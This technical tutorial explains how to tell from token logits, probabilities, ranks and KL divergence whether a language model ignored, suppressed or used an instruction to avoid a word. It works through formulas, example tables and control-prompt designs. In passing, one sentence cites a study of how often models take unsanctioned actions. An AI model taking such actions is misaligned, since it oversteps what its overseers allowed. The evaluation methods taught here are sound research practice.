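# Has a language model ignored an instruction or suppressed a word? Diagnosis from token logits, probability and rank

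## How a model's scores become an answer, and why the answer alone is ambiguous

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it scores every piece that could come next, and a selection routine picks one. Readers see only the chosen pieces. The scores often show more, particularly when it is unclear whether the model followed an instruction.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of France and tells the model not to use the word "Paris". The model could comply by answering "the city on the Seine" or by saying that it cannot answer without the word, but it often answers "Paris" anyway. A checker that searches the reply for "Paris" records a fail if the word is there and a pass if it is not, but neither result shows what effect the instruction had.

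### From scores to words

The pieces are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026). One word can correspond to several tokens. "Paris" with a space in front of it and "Paris" without one usually count as different tokens, and "paris" and "PARIS" are different again. Rana therefore adds up the probabilities of six spellings to work out how likely a model is to answer "Paris", and leaves out "Parisian", which is a different word that starts the same way.

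For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit. It first condenses all the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*. Each token *i* has a list of its own of the same length, *w*, whose values stay fixed once training ends. The logit *z* is the two lists multiplied entry by entry and summed, plus a constant *b* for that token:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

A logit can be positive or negative, and taken alone its size means little. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out, adding 1 to every logit would leave the output exactly as it was. Only the comparison with other tokens counts, and the softmax function makes that comparison. It turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and sum to 1:

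$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so the probability of "Paris" can fall when another token's logit rises, even if the logit of "Paris" stays the same.

Suppose the user wants a one-word answer and the vocabulary holds only four tokens. The table uses invented numbers to show each token's probability when "Paris" has a logit of 6, and again after something lowers only that logit.

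| Token | Logit | Probability | Probability if the logit of "Paris" falls to 3.5 | Probability if it falls to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 6 | 0.930 | 0.523 | 0.287 |
| France | 3 | 0.046 | 0.317 | 0.474 |
| Lyon | 2 | 0.017 | 0.117 | 0.174 |
| London | 1 | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.064 |

A token's rank is its position when all tokens are sorted from highest score to lowest. "Paris" has rank 1 at a logit of 6 and keeps that rank at 3.5. At 2.5 it drops to rank 2, behind "France".

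The decoding routine can pick a token from these numbers greedily or by sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the token of rank 1, so the same scores always give the same word. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line divided into segments, each proportional in length to a token's probability. "Paris" has a probability of 0.287 but is not ranked first, so greedy decoding never returns it, while sampling returns it about 29% of the time.

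Most services also let users adjust the probabilities before a token is drawn, or fix the adjustment themselves. Temperature is a constant that divides every logit before the softmax. A low temperature favours the most probable token. At 0.2, the chance of drawing "Paris" in the last column falls from 29% to under 8%, although the model's logits are the same. Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a chosen total probability, such as 0.9. A test result therefore depends partly on settings unrelated to how the model handled the instruction.

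After the routine picks a token, the program appends it to the text and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. "Paris" therefore need not come first. A reply may open with "The" and continue "capital of France is Paris", in which case the score for "Paris" at the first position would be misleadingly low. Rana mostly avoids this problem by asking for exactly one English word.

### Where the instruction comes in

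The model receives the instruction "Do not use the word Paris" as text, like the rest of its input. Its tokens come before the token the model has to predict, along with the question, any general instructions from the developer and the conversation so far. The instruction's tokens can influence *h* through attention, which combines information from earlier positions, and *h* determines the logits.

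The lists *w* are the same for every prompt, so an instruction can lower the score of "Paris" only by changing *h*, which will usually shift the scores of many other tokens too. The model's arithmetic never checks the chosen token against the instruction. A developer who wants a guarantee has to enforce it outside the model, for instance with a program that removes the token from the candidates before the draw, or one that rejects any reply containing the word. Training makes the model more or less responsive to instructions in the prompt, and one has to measure how responsive it is to this instruction with this question.

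A further complication is that the request contains the word "Paris", so attention can draw on either the prohibition or the prohibited word.

### What a fail and a pass can mean

If the reply is "Paris", the instruction may have had no effect on the scores, or it may have had a considerable effect that fell short. In the invented example, cutting the logit of "Paris" from 6 to 3.5 removes nearly half of its probability, but greedy decoding still returns "Paris". Rana describes a contest between two pressures, one from the question towards its natural answer and one from the instruction away from it. From a fail, we can infer that the question's pressure was stronger, but not how strong either pressure was.

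The instruction may also have made "Paris" more likely, since naming the word can act as a cue. In the capital question, its probability can't rise much because "Paris" is close to certain from the start. It could rise much more with a looser question. Asked to name any French city, a model might answer "Lyon" without the prohibition but "Paris" with it, because the prohibition mentions "Paris".

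A reply that passes the checker is no easier to interpret. Suppose the reply is "France", which passes although it is not a capital or even a city. The last column of the table shows how this can happen. "Paris" became less likely and the runner-up, "France", took its place, while "France", "Lyon" and "London" kept the same proportions to one another. The instruction suppressed "Paris" but did not make a better answer more likely relative to the other words.

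"Lutetia", the Roman name for the city, is unlikely to rank second when the question is asked without the ban. If the model gives that reply, it suggests that the instruction raised the scores of answers that both fit the question and respect the ban, which is closer to what most people mean by following an instruction. The text alone cannot establish this, because an acceptable answer may already have ranked next without the instruction.

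A model may also pass for reasons unrelated to the instruction. If it would have said "Lyon" anyway when asked for a French city, it passes with or without the prohibition. Distinguishing these cases requires a second set of scores, from a comparison prompt that omits the instruction or changes it in a controlled way.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the general problem for experiments that alter a model's internal activity. Accuracy and rank are all-or-nothing measures. They miss any change, however large, that stops short of a threshold, and they can make the small change that crosses it look responsible for the whole effect. Here, lowering the logit of "Paris" by 2.5 points leaves the greedy answer unchanged, but lowering it by one more point changes the answer. Someone who compared only the answers would conclude that the last point caused the entire effect.

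### Why the difference matters

The right remedy depends on the kind of failure. If naming "Paris" raised its probability, the obvious step is to stop naming it. Rana suggests banning the category instead, as in "Do not mention any cities", and expects this to help with failures of that kind, but not when the question itself makes "Paris" too likely for the instruction to overcome. This is a reasoned guess, because Rana has not tested the alternative wordings. When the question makes the word too likely, Rana recommends filtering the reply after the model has written it. If the scores do not change at all, the first thing to rule out is that the instruction never reached the model, for example because the software cut it off or put it in the wrong place.

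Passes are the greater worry for an evaluator. If the forbidden word was never a likely answer to the test questions, a model that ignores the instruction will still have a high compliance rate. Even when the instruction did have an effect, the margin may be small. In the invented example, "France" scores half a point higher than "Paris", and a slightly different *h* could reverse that order.

Rewording an instruction is one way to get a slightly different *h*, and there is good evidence that wording alone can change how often models comply. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on the same 100 tasks, with the same required word counts and automatic checker. When the instruction read "Answer using exactly N words", 49.5% of replies had the right length, compared with 28.9% when it read "Avoid using any number of words other than N".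 Negative phrasing alone does not explain the drop, since another "avoid" wording lowered compliance by only 2.6 points, and in a nine-model comparison a positive sentence that put the number later lowered it by 18.2 points.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. For each of 541 test prompts, a model had to pass ten close variants, some reworded and others with an extra request or a slightly altered constraint. GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models tested, complied with 95.9% of the original prompts, but its score fell by 18.3% in relative terms when all ten variants had to pass. These results show that passing on one wording is weak evidence that a model reliably follows an instruction. They do not show whether the lost passes were the ones with narrow margins in token scores, because both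 teams judged only the finished text.

A narrow pass can become a failure when the same prompt is sampled repeatedly. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.287, a tester who draws three replies has a 36% chance of seeing no failure. With sixteen replies, that chance is below 0.5%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of a prompt's failure rate stabilize after roughly 20 to 50 samples, far more than many evaluations draw. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) uses the term "brittle successes" for a related pattern in reasoning problems, where the greedy answer is correct but only a small minority of the sampled attempts are, for example fewer than 30%.

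Much smaller probabilities also matter once a model is in wide use. A word with a probability of one in ten thousand will almost certainly not appear in a hundred test replies, but should appear about a hundred times in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes this point about harmful outputs, and uses probabilities measured in a small test to forecast behavior at a larger scale. A count of passes would not be enough for such a forecast, because a prompt that fails once in fifty replies and one that fails once in a million can both pass every trial in a short test.

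### Which models allow this reading

Only some models expose these numbers. Open-weight models expose all of them, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and read every token's logit. Rana used an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has seven billion parameters and ran on a single graphics processor.

Some hosted services return probabilities for only a few tokens. Together AI, which runs models for other developers, reports the natural logarithm of the probability of the chosen token and of up to 20 likely alternatives at each position. Taking the exponential gives the probability. A user can therefore track "Paris" while it stays near the top. If the instruction pushes it off the list, the user learns only that it is now less likely than the tokens still there, not by how much. Many of the strongest commercial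 models do not return even these probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists token probabilities among the options that the company's newest models do not support.

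## Logit difference, probability and rank: what each measures and misses

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, so a tester comparing the scores with and without an instruction has to summarize them. The usual summaries are the difference between two logits, the probability of one token, and that token's rank. All three come from the same logits, but they can make the same change look large or small. For example, an instruction can cut a word's probability by a third without changing its rank, or divide its odds by fifty while lowering its probability by only five percentage points.

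### Why one logit means little across prompts

Adding a constant *c* to every logit changes nothing, because the constant cancels in the softmax:

$$\frac{\exp(z_i + c)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j + c)} = \frac{e^c \exp(z_i)}{e^c \sum_j \exp(z_j)} = p_i$$

*Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) compares a reference run of a model with a second run and shows how a constant shift in the logits can distort an error measure. If every logit is higher by *c* in the second run, the mean squared error between the raw logits is *c*², although the two runs assign identical probabilities.

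Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A tester who sees the logit of "Paris" fall from 10 to 8 after adding a ban therefore can't tell from that drop alone whether the ban worked. If every other logit also fell by 2, the ban had no effect on the probabilities. The ban could also work while the logit stays at 10, because the other logits rise. Lowering the logit of "Paris" by 4 produces the same probabilities as raising every other logit by 4, so the output can't show which happened.

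Differences between logits avoid the problem. Dividing the probability of token *a* by that of token *b* cancels the softmax denominator, which leaves

$$z_a - z_b = \log \frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

The logit difference between tokens *a* and *b* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, measured in nats. A difference of 1 nat means that *a* is about 2.72 times as likely as *b*, and a difference of 5 nats means about 148 times as likely.

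### The target against every other token

A logit difference needs a named opponent. That suits a question with two obvious candidates, but a forbidden word often has no single rival. A model that avoids "Paris" might begin its reply with "Lyon", "The" or "Sorry". The log-odds sets the target token *t* against all the others at once:

$$L = \log \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t} = z_t - \log \sum_{j \neq t} \exp(z_j)$$

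On the right, the target's logit stands against a single number that combines the logits of all the other tokens. If only the target's logit falls by *d*, the first term falls by *d* and the second stays where it was, so the log-odds falls by exactly *d*. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, prove this property and use log-odds to study Llama-2, a family of open-weight models from Meta, on factual statements that the models must complete without giving the correct answer. The new probability follows from the old one:

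$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}\, e^{-d}}{1 - p_{\text{old}} + p_{\text{old}}\, e^{-d}}$$

The rule does not work in reverse, because a fall of 4 nats in the log-odds can come either from a drop of 4 in the target's logit or from a rise in one competitor's logit.

### One example, several measurements

Suppose the logits without any instruction are 10 for "Paris", 5 for "Lyon", 4 for "The" and 3 for "Rome". The table shows what happens if a ban lowers the logit of "Paris" by 4 or by 5.5 and leaves the others unchanged.

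| | No ban | "Paris" lowered by 4 | "Paris" lowered by 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Paris" | 10 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.990 | 0.644 | 0.287 |
| Log-odds of "Paris" | 4.59 | 0.59 | −0.91 |
| Logit difference, "Paris" minus "Lyon" | 5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Rank of "Paris" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Greedy answer | Paris | Paris | Lyon |

In both the failure and the pass, the ban pushes down one word and does nothing else. The drops differ only in size, by 1.5 nats. Even after the larger drop, sampling would return "Paris" 29% of the time.

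Raising "Lyon" from 5 to 9.4 while "Paris" stays at 10 gives "Paris" the same probability (0.644), log-odds (0.59) and rank (1) as lowering its own logit by 4. A tester who records only these three scores for the target therefore cannot tell whether the target was suppressed or a rival was boosted. The difference appears only among the other tokens. "Lyon" stays 1 nat above "The" when the ban lowers "Paris", but ends up 5.4 nats above it when "Lyon" itself rises.

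### Large changes that look small

Probability runs from 0 to 1 and changes little near either end, even when the logits change a lot, an effect known as saturation. A fall from 0.999 to 0.95 is only 5 percentage points, but it reduces the odds from 999:1 to 19:1, a drop of about 4 nats in log-odds. The same 4-nat drop took "Paris" from 0.990 to 0.644 in the table, a loss of 35 percentage points. The two losses differ only because the starting probabilities differ.

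For a small change *δ* in the target's logit, the probability changes by roughly *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5, but only 0.001 when it is 0.999. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) adds a fixed, learned amount to each token's logit, and the effect on the token's probability likewise varies with the text before it. The paper therefore summarizes the effect by the average change in log-probability at the places where the token actually appears.

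Taking the logarithm of the probability makes changes easier to see only when the probability is low. Wang and colleagues consider a token that goes from 99% to 99.9999%. If the other logits stay fixed, the token's logit and log-odds both rise by 9.22, but its probability rises by less than one percentage point and its log-probability by only 0.01 nats. This matters for forbidden words because testers often forbid a word that the model was almost certain to say.

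Rana measures suppression as the baseline probability minus the instructed probability, P0 − P1. When the forbidden word was very likely to begin with, its average probability fell from 0.94 to 0.86 where the model went on to fail and from 0.93 to 0.22 where it succeeded. The second drop is almost nine times the first in probability (0.71 against 0.08), but only about four times the first in log-odds (about 3.9 against 0.9 nats). The conversion is rough because the log-odds of an average is not the average of the log-odds, but it suggests that the probability scale understates the instruction's effect in the failures.

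The low end causes trouble too. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, asked models whether actions were morally acceptable and found that "acceptable" had a probability below 0.1 in 59% of the benchmark examples. Shifts in probability were therefore negligible where shifts in logits were still measurable. Shi used a logit difference between two groups of words, *A* for approval and *U* for disapproval:

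$$\log \sum_{t \in A} p_t - \log \sum_{t \in U} p_t$$

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several measures for contrasting words for living and non-living things. It chose the average logit difference, partly because the probability-based measures compressed the results into a narrow range.

The same argument applies to rates of behavior. *Propensity Inference* (2026) studies how often models take unsanctioned actions, and reports odds ratios instead of differences in percentage points. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first multiplies the rate by five. Rises from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds.

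A logarithmic scale can mislead in the opposite direction. In log-odds, a fall from one in a million to one in a hundred million is 4.6 nats, and so is a fall from 50% to 1%. Few users would notice the first change, but the second takes a word from half of replies to one in a hundred. Probability is the right measure of how often people will see the forbidden word.

### What rank leaves out

Rank is a narrower measure that shows which token greedy decoding will choose. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses the rank of the chosen token as one of several signals for predicting whether a model's answer is correct, and describes it as a more direct proxy than probability for what a decoding routine is likely to produce. Temperature does not affect rank, because dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps their order. Some software counts ranks from 0, as Heimersheim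 and Nanda do, so it is worth checking whether the top token has rank 0 or 1.

However, rank does not change between crossings. In the table's example, "Paris" keeps rank 1 until its logit falls to 5, by which point its probability has dropped from 0.990 to 0.40. A further drop of 2 nats moves it from first place to last, behind all three competitors.

Far down the list, by contrast, a small change in a logit can move a word by thousands of places, because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of improbable tokens, many with similar scores. A fall from rank 5,000 to rank 9,000 may correspond to only a fraction of a nat. A high rank also doesn't guarantee a high probability. A token can rank first with a probability of 0.2 if the remaining probability is spread over many others.

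### A clear preference between two unlikely answers

A logit difference compares two tokens but doesn't measure how likely the model is to produce either. This affects how to read a result in *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026). Dahiya and Blondin studied Pythia, a family of open-weight models whose developers saved many intermediate versions during training. The task was to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs once. For each prompt, they subtracted the logit of the repeated name from that of the correct name. They call the share of prompts with a positive difference forced-choice accuracy, and guessing would give 0.5.

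Early in training, accuracy fell below chance before recovering. At the lowest point, the version with 160 million parameters scored 0.317, and its mean logit difference was −0.753. From those two numbers one might picture a model that usually answers "John". The full scores show something else:

| At the lowest point, 160 million parameters | Correct name | Repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.0118 | 0.0238 |
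| Mean rank | 29.4 | 14.9 |
| Median rank | 13 | 7 |

The model favored the wrong name over the right one, but the two names together had less than 4% of the probability. Greedy decoding produced neither name on 98.67% of prompts.

The preference was real, as it appeared in nine further training runs of the same size, with an average accuracy of 27.7% at the lowest point. The repeated name also had the better median rank in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Dahiya and Blondin calculated the difference in log-probabilities separately and confirmed that it equalled the logit difference, as it must when both tokens are scored at the same position in the same run. By the end of training, the mean logit difference for the smallest of the three models had risen to +3.79.

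The logarithm of the ratio between the two mean probabilities is −0.70, while the mean logit difference is −0.753. Both are correct, but they differ because the first averages before taking logarithms and the second averages afterwards. The mean ranks are about twice the medians, which suggests that a minority of prompts with very poor ranks pull the means up. A result is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of average it uses.

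The experiment also shows that a logit difference can improve without the correct answer gaining much. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the second "John" with a third name, the difference moved 0.833 towards the correct answer. The logit of the originally repeated name fell by 0.681, while that of the correct name rose by only 0.152. This breakdown relies on raw logits from two different prompts, so the arbitrary constant could affect it. A safer measure in the same study compares the correct name with whichever scores higher, the repeated name or an unrelated name absent from the prompt. The correct name then has to gain on the unrelated name as well as the repeated one.

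Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the mathematical reason why a shift between unlikely tokens matters so little. Take "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" might each have a probability of one half. Raising one logit by a small amount *ε* and lowering the other by the same amount changes the prediction by about *ε*²/2. Xu measures this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two whole probability distributions:

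$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

The same change in the logit difference between two improbable tokens has almost no effect on the prediction. For small changes, each pair of tokens contributes to the effect in proportion to the product of their probabilities.

In a test of a ban on "Paris", the model may be about to open its reply with "The". At that position, the ban may change the logit difference between "Paris" and "Lyon" by several nats without visibly affecting the first word.

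### How researchers came to favor logit differences

Much of the published advice on these measures comes from activation patching, an experiment that copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which parts matter. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) examined how much the results depend on the measure, using the Mary-and-John task with GPT-2 small, an early open-weight model from OpenAI. Earlier work had found two components in the model that lower the correct name's logit. Zhang and Nanda counted a component as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

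Logit difference detected both components that push the correct name down, but probability missed one. In the altered prompts used as the starting point, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so a component could lower it by at most 0.03. Detection required a drop of about 0.027, and the missed component caused a drop of 0.022. In a second version, unrelated names replaced those in the original sentence, which cut the starting probability to 0.0005. Probability then missed both components, while logit difference still detected them. Zhang and Nanda recommended logit difference and advised against probability in general.

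The same floor applies to instructions. If a word has a probability of 0.03 without a ban, a ban can lower it by at most 0.03, however strongly the ban affects the logits. An average of P0 − P1 over many questions therefore gives little weight to questions where the forbidden word was already unlikely without the ban.

Zhang and Nanda had another reason for their choice. If a component raises the logits of all names equally, it makes "Mary" more probable but does not affect the choice between "Mary" and "John". The logit difference between the two names cancels out this equal increase.

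Heimersheim and Nanda came to a similar view in 2024 but recommended calculating several measures, since doing so takes little extra work. Where the measures disagree, they trust logit difference most, partly because the vector that determines the logits is a sum of contributions from many components. A component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, whereas its effect on a probability depends on what all the others have contributed. They illustrate how the measures differ with GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". As they patched one layer after another, the rank of the answer jumped around layer 15 and was otherwise flat. Its probability rose sharply around layer 17 and then levelled off, while the logit difference rose only modestly around that layer.

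Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a logit difference can improve because the model got worse at everything. If an intervention damages the model so that its scores become more even, a wrong answer that started with a high probability will fall, and the difference will move towards the right answer. Similarly, suppose that adding a long instruction to the capital question halves all four logits, to 5, 2.5, 2 and 1.5. The log-odds of "Paris" fall by 2.8 nats, which looks like substantial suppression, but the order of the tokens is the same and the change was not specific to "Paris". They advise checking the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers. In this case a tester would also need a comparison prompt with an equally long instruction that bans some other word.

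Both papers describe KL divergence as reasonable for comparing complete outputs. It reacts to changes anywhere in the vocabulary, including ones a tester did not think to look for. However, it cannot show whether a particular token, such as "Paris", became more or less likely.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026) describes logit difference as standard in patching experiments, though researchers often report other measures beside it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) adds the log-probability of each answer, so readers can see which side of the difference changed. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds the difference between the two probabilities. This difference stays near zero when both answers are unlikely, as with the early Pythia model, where it would be only about −0.012. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used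 both logits and probabilities to study multiple-choice questions. Probabilities helped them compare models whose logits have different scales, and distinguish a change in the answer tokens from a shift across the whole vocabulary.

Choosing a sound measure is not enough, because the experiment can also distort the results. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such measures rank circuits, which are subsets of a model's components proposed as the explanation of a behavior. Logit difference, probability difference and KL divergence all sometimes favored the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well. With KL divergence, this happened in 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs in one set of comparisons, depending on the method used to find the circuits. Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the experiment, which replaces the signals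 around a circuit and so changes the inputs it receives. A test that only compares prompts leaves the model intact and avoids that distortion, but it still depends on how well the prompts match, whichever measure is used.

### Which measure answers which question

| Measure | Question it answers | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit of one token | How high is the score before normalization? | Across prompts, because a constant added to every logit changes it but not the output |
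| Logit difference between two tokens | How strongly does the model favor one named answer over another? | When both are unlikely, or when the scores merely become more even |
| Log-odds of the target | How far did the target move against all other tokens combined? | When a rival rose and the target did not fall, or when the change is too far down the scale to matter in use |
| Probability of the target | How often will sampling at temperature 1 produce it? | Near 0 and 1, where large changes in the logits look small |
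| Log-probability of the target | By what factor did its probability change? | Near 1, where it hardly moves |
| Rank of the target | Will greedy decoding choose it? | Between crossings, where it does not change, and far down the list, where tiny changes move it a long way |
| KL divergence | How much did the whole set of probabilities change? | When direction matters, because a rise and a fall both count as change |

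## What ignoring, suppressing and using an instruction each predict

Saying that a model ignored, suppressed or used an instruction is a claim about how the instruction changed the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Each claim predicts a different pattern of changes that a tester can look for.

If a model *ignores* the ban on "Paris", the ban's content doesn't affect the scores. Replacing it with a similar control sentence that bans an unrelated word should leave the probabilities almost unchanged. They will rarely be identical, because any change to the prompt changes *h*, the list of numbers that determines the logits. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand how small a change to treat as no change. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied how models pick a number when every number in a range is acceptable. They treated changes of 0.05 nats or less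 in the log ratio of two answers' probabilities as unresolved, a practical cutoff rather than a statistical test. The tester could also reword the control prompt several times and measure how much the scores vary.

Pure *suppression* lowers the target's score and keeps the other tokens' probabilities in the same proportions to one another. "Paris" becomes less likely, and the token that was already next most likely gains the most probability.

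A model *uses* the ban if it shifts probability towards answers that satisfy the ban, and does so only on questions the ban affects. "The city on the Seine" should become more likely when the question is about the capital of France, but the answer to a question about the capital of Italy should barely change. Showing that a model uses the ban therefore takes at least two questions, one that the ban affects and one that it does not.

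These definitions describe changes in scores and don't measure understanding. A model can also combine the patterns, for example by strongly suppressing "Paris" while slightly raising the score of a better answer.

### The ratio test

Suppose an instruction changes the logit of each token *i* by an amount *δ*. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities then changes only if their logits changed by different amounts:

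$$\frac{p'_a}{p'_b} = \frac{p_a}{p_b}\, e^{\delta_a - \delta_b}$$

Under pure suppression, *δ* is the same for every token except the target. The exponential is then 1 for any pair of other tokens, so their ratio does not change. If the ratio changes by more than the chosen margin, the instruction did something besides lowering the target.

The table continues the four-token example. In both instructed cases, the logit of "Paris" falls by 5.5. In the last column, the model also prepares to answer "The city on the Seine", which raises the logit of "The" from 4 to 8.

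| | No ban | Pure suppression | Preparing "The city on the Seine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of "Paris", "Lyon", "The", "Rome" | 10, 5, 4, 3 | 4.5, 5, 4, 3 | 4.5, 5, 8, 3 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.990 | 0.287 | 0.028 |
| Probability of "Lyon" | 0.007 | 0.474 | 0.046 |
| Probability of "The" | 0.002 | 0.174 | 0.920 |
| Probability of "Rome" | 0.001 | 0.064 | 0.006 |
| "Lyon" divided by "The" | 2.72 | 2.72 | 0.05 |

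Pure suppression makes "Lyon" about 70 times as likely as before, but "Lyon" stays 2.72 times as likely as "The". In the last column, that ratio drops to 0.05. A checker that searches for "Paris" would pass both replies, and the logit of "Paris" is the same in both.

The test follows from the softmax formula, not from experiments on models. An earlier form of the idea is the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) explains that the axiom is equivalent to the condition that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. The extreme case of suppression is removing "Paris" from the options altogether.

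*Constraint-Aware Training* (Kim, 2026) uses the same split for program generation. The probability of an allowed token is the total probability of all allowed tokens multiplied by that token's share of the total. In Kim's example, a program may refer to the variables *x* and *y* but not to *z*, which is undefined. If their probabilities go from 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the allowed total rises from 0.6 to 0.9, but *x* and *y* still have equal shares. Pure suppression changes only the total, while using the instruction also changes the shares, unless they already favored answers that satisfy the constraint.

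A single pair of tokens might miss a change elsewhere in the vocabulary. The KL divergence of the instructed distribution *p′* from the baseline *p* covers all pairs at once, and it separates into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p) = D_{\text{target}} + (1 - p'_t)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r' \,\|\, r)$$

The first part measures the shift in probability between the target *t* and all other tokens combined. In the second, *r* and *r′* are the probabilities of the other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. This part weights each token by its probability under the instruction, so thousands of very unlikely tokens do not dominate the result. In the example, pure suppression gives 2.68 nats for the first part and 0 for the second, while preparing "The city on the Seine" gives 4.35 and 1.11.

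Huang and Liu applied this reasoning to a model that had to choose a number between 1 and 30. They changed the activity of one internal unit in Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, across eighteen versions of the prompt. In every version, numbers starting with 2 became less likely relative to numbers starting with 1. The log ratio of 17 to 15 also fell in all eighteen, by a median of 0.282 nats. Both numbers start with 1, so their ratio would have stayed the same if the edit had only shifted probability between the two groups. The edit must therefore have also changed the relative probabilities of numbers within a group. The same check works for an instruction, though this edit was not one.

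### What can upset the ratio test

A prompt can almost never produce exact pure suppression. It affects the logits only through *h*, and a change of Δ*h* moves each token's logit by *w* · Δ*h*, where *w* is a fixed list of numbers for that token. Pure suppression would require this product to be the same for every token but one. That puts tens of thousands of conditions on Δ*h*, which typically has only a few thousand entries. The logits of tokens with similar lists tend to move together, so lowering the logit of "Paris" will usually lower that of "PARIS" and perhaps "Parisian" too.

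A related difficulty is the red bus / blue bus problem from choice theory, which *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) cites as a reason to doubt that odds stay fixed when the options change. Suppose a commuter takes the car and a red bus equally often. If the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the commuter may split the bus trips between the two colors and drive as often as before. The ratio of car trips to red bus trips has then changed, although neither option has become more or less attractive. Spellings of one word are near-duplicates like the two buses, so the remedy is to treat them all as one target and compare ratios only among tokens outside that group.

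Forbidding a word may also make the reply more formal or apologetic, which would make "The" or "Sorry" more likely as the first token and change the ratio of "Lyon" to "The". A changed ratio is therefore evidence against pure suppression, but not evidence that the model used the instruction. A reply that begins with "The" may still go on to say "Paris", so the tester has to score complete continuations or let the model finish and read the result. Comparing the result with a control prompt that forbids an irrelevant word also helps, because the control should change the style in much the same way.

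### Control prompts

| Sentence added to the question | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| None | The target was unlikely from the start |
| "Do not use the word violin." | Any prohibition, or any extra sentence, would have had the same effect |
| "The word Paris has five letters." | Seeing the word was enough to change its score |
| "Use the word Paris." | The model reacts to the word in the same way whether the sentence requests or forbids it |

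The prompt without an instruction supplies the baseline probability, P0. It is the easiest control and often the only one. Rana compared the ban with this baseline alone, and *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) also used a neutral condition without the instruction. Adding "Do not use the word Paris" puts both a prohibition and the word "Paris" in the prompt. If mentioning the word raises its score by 2 nats and the prohibition lowers it by 2, the comparison shows no change, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model ignored the instruction.

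Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) encountered this mixture in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*. They recorded a model's internal state with and without a request to leave out a particular word, and used the difference to represent the request. Adding this difference to the model's state made the word more likely instead of less likely. The difference had evidently captured the word's presence more strongly than the prohibition. They got the intended effect by computing the difference for a request to *include* the word and subtracting that.

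The irrelevant-word control keeps the prohibition and changes only the forbidden word. Wang and colleagues used this design to compare forbidding "California", the correct answer, with forbidding "Florida". The two control sentences should also match in length and position. Zhan and colleagues found that lengthening a positive instruction about word count without changing its meaning lowered compliance from 54.9% to 48.2% across nine models. Compliance with their "avoid" wording was only 2.9 points lower than with a positive sentence that also put the number late.

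The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, five versions of each prompt. One version was "Describe an arctic environment." The other four added a request to include "white bear", a ban on mentioning it, a ban on a paraphrase of it, or a ban on mentioning flowers. They measured how close in meaning each reply was to the forbidden concept.

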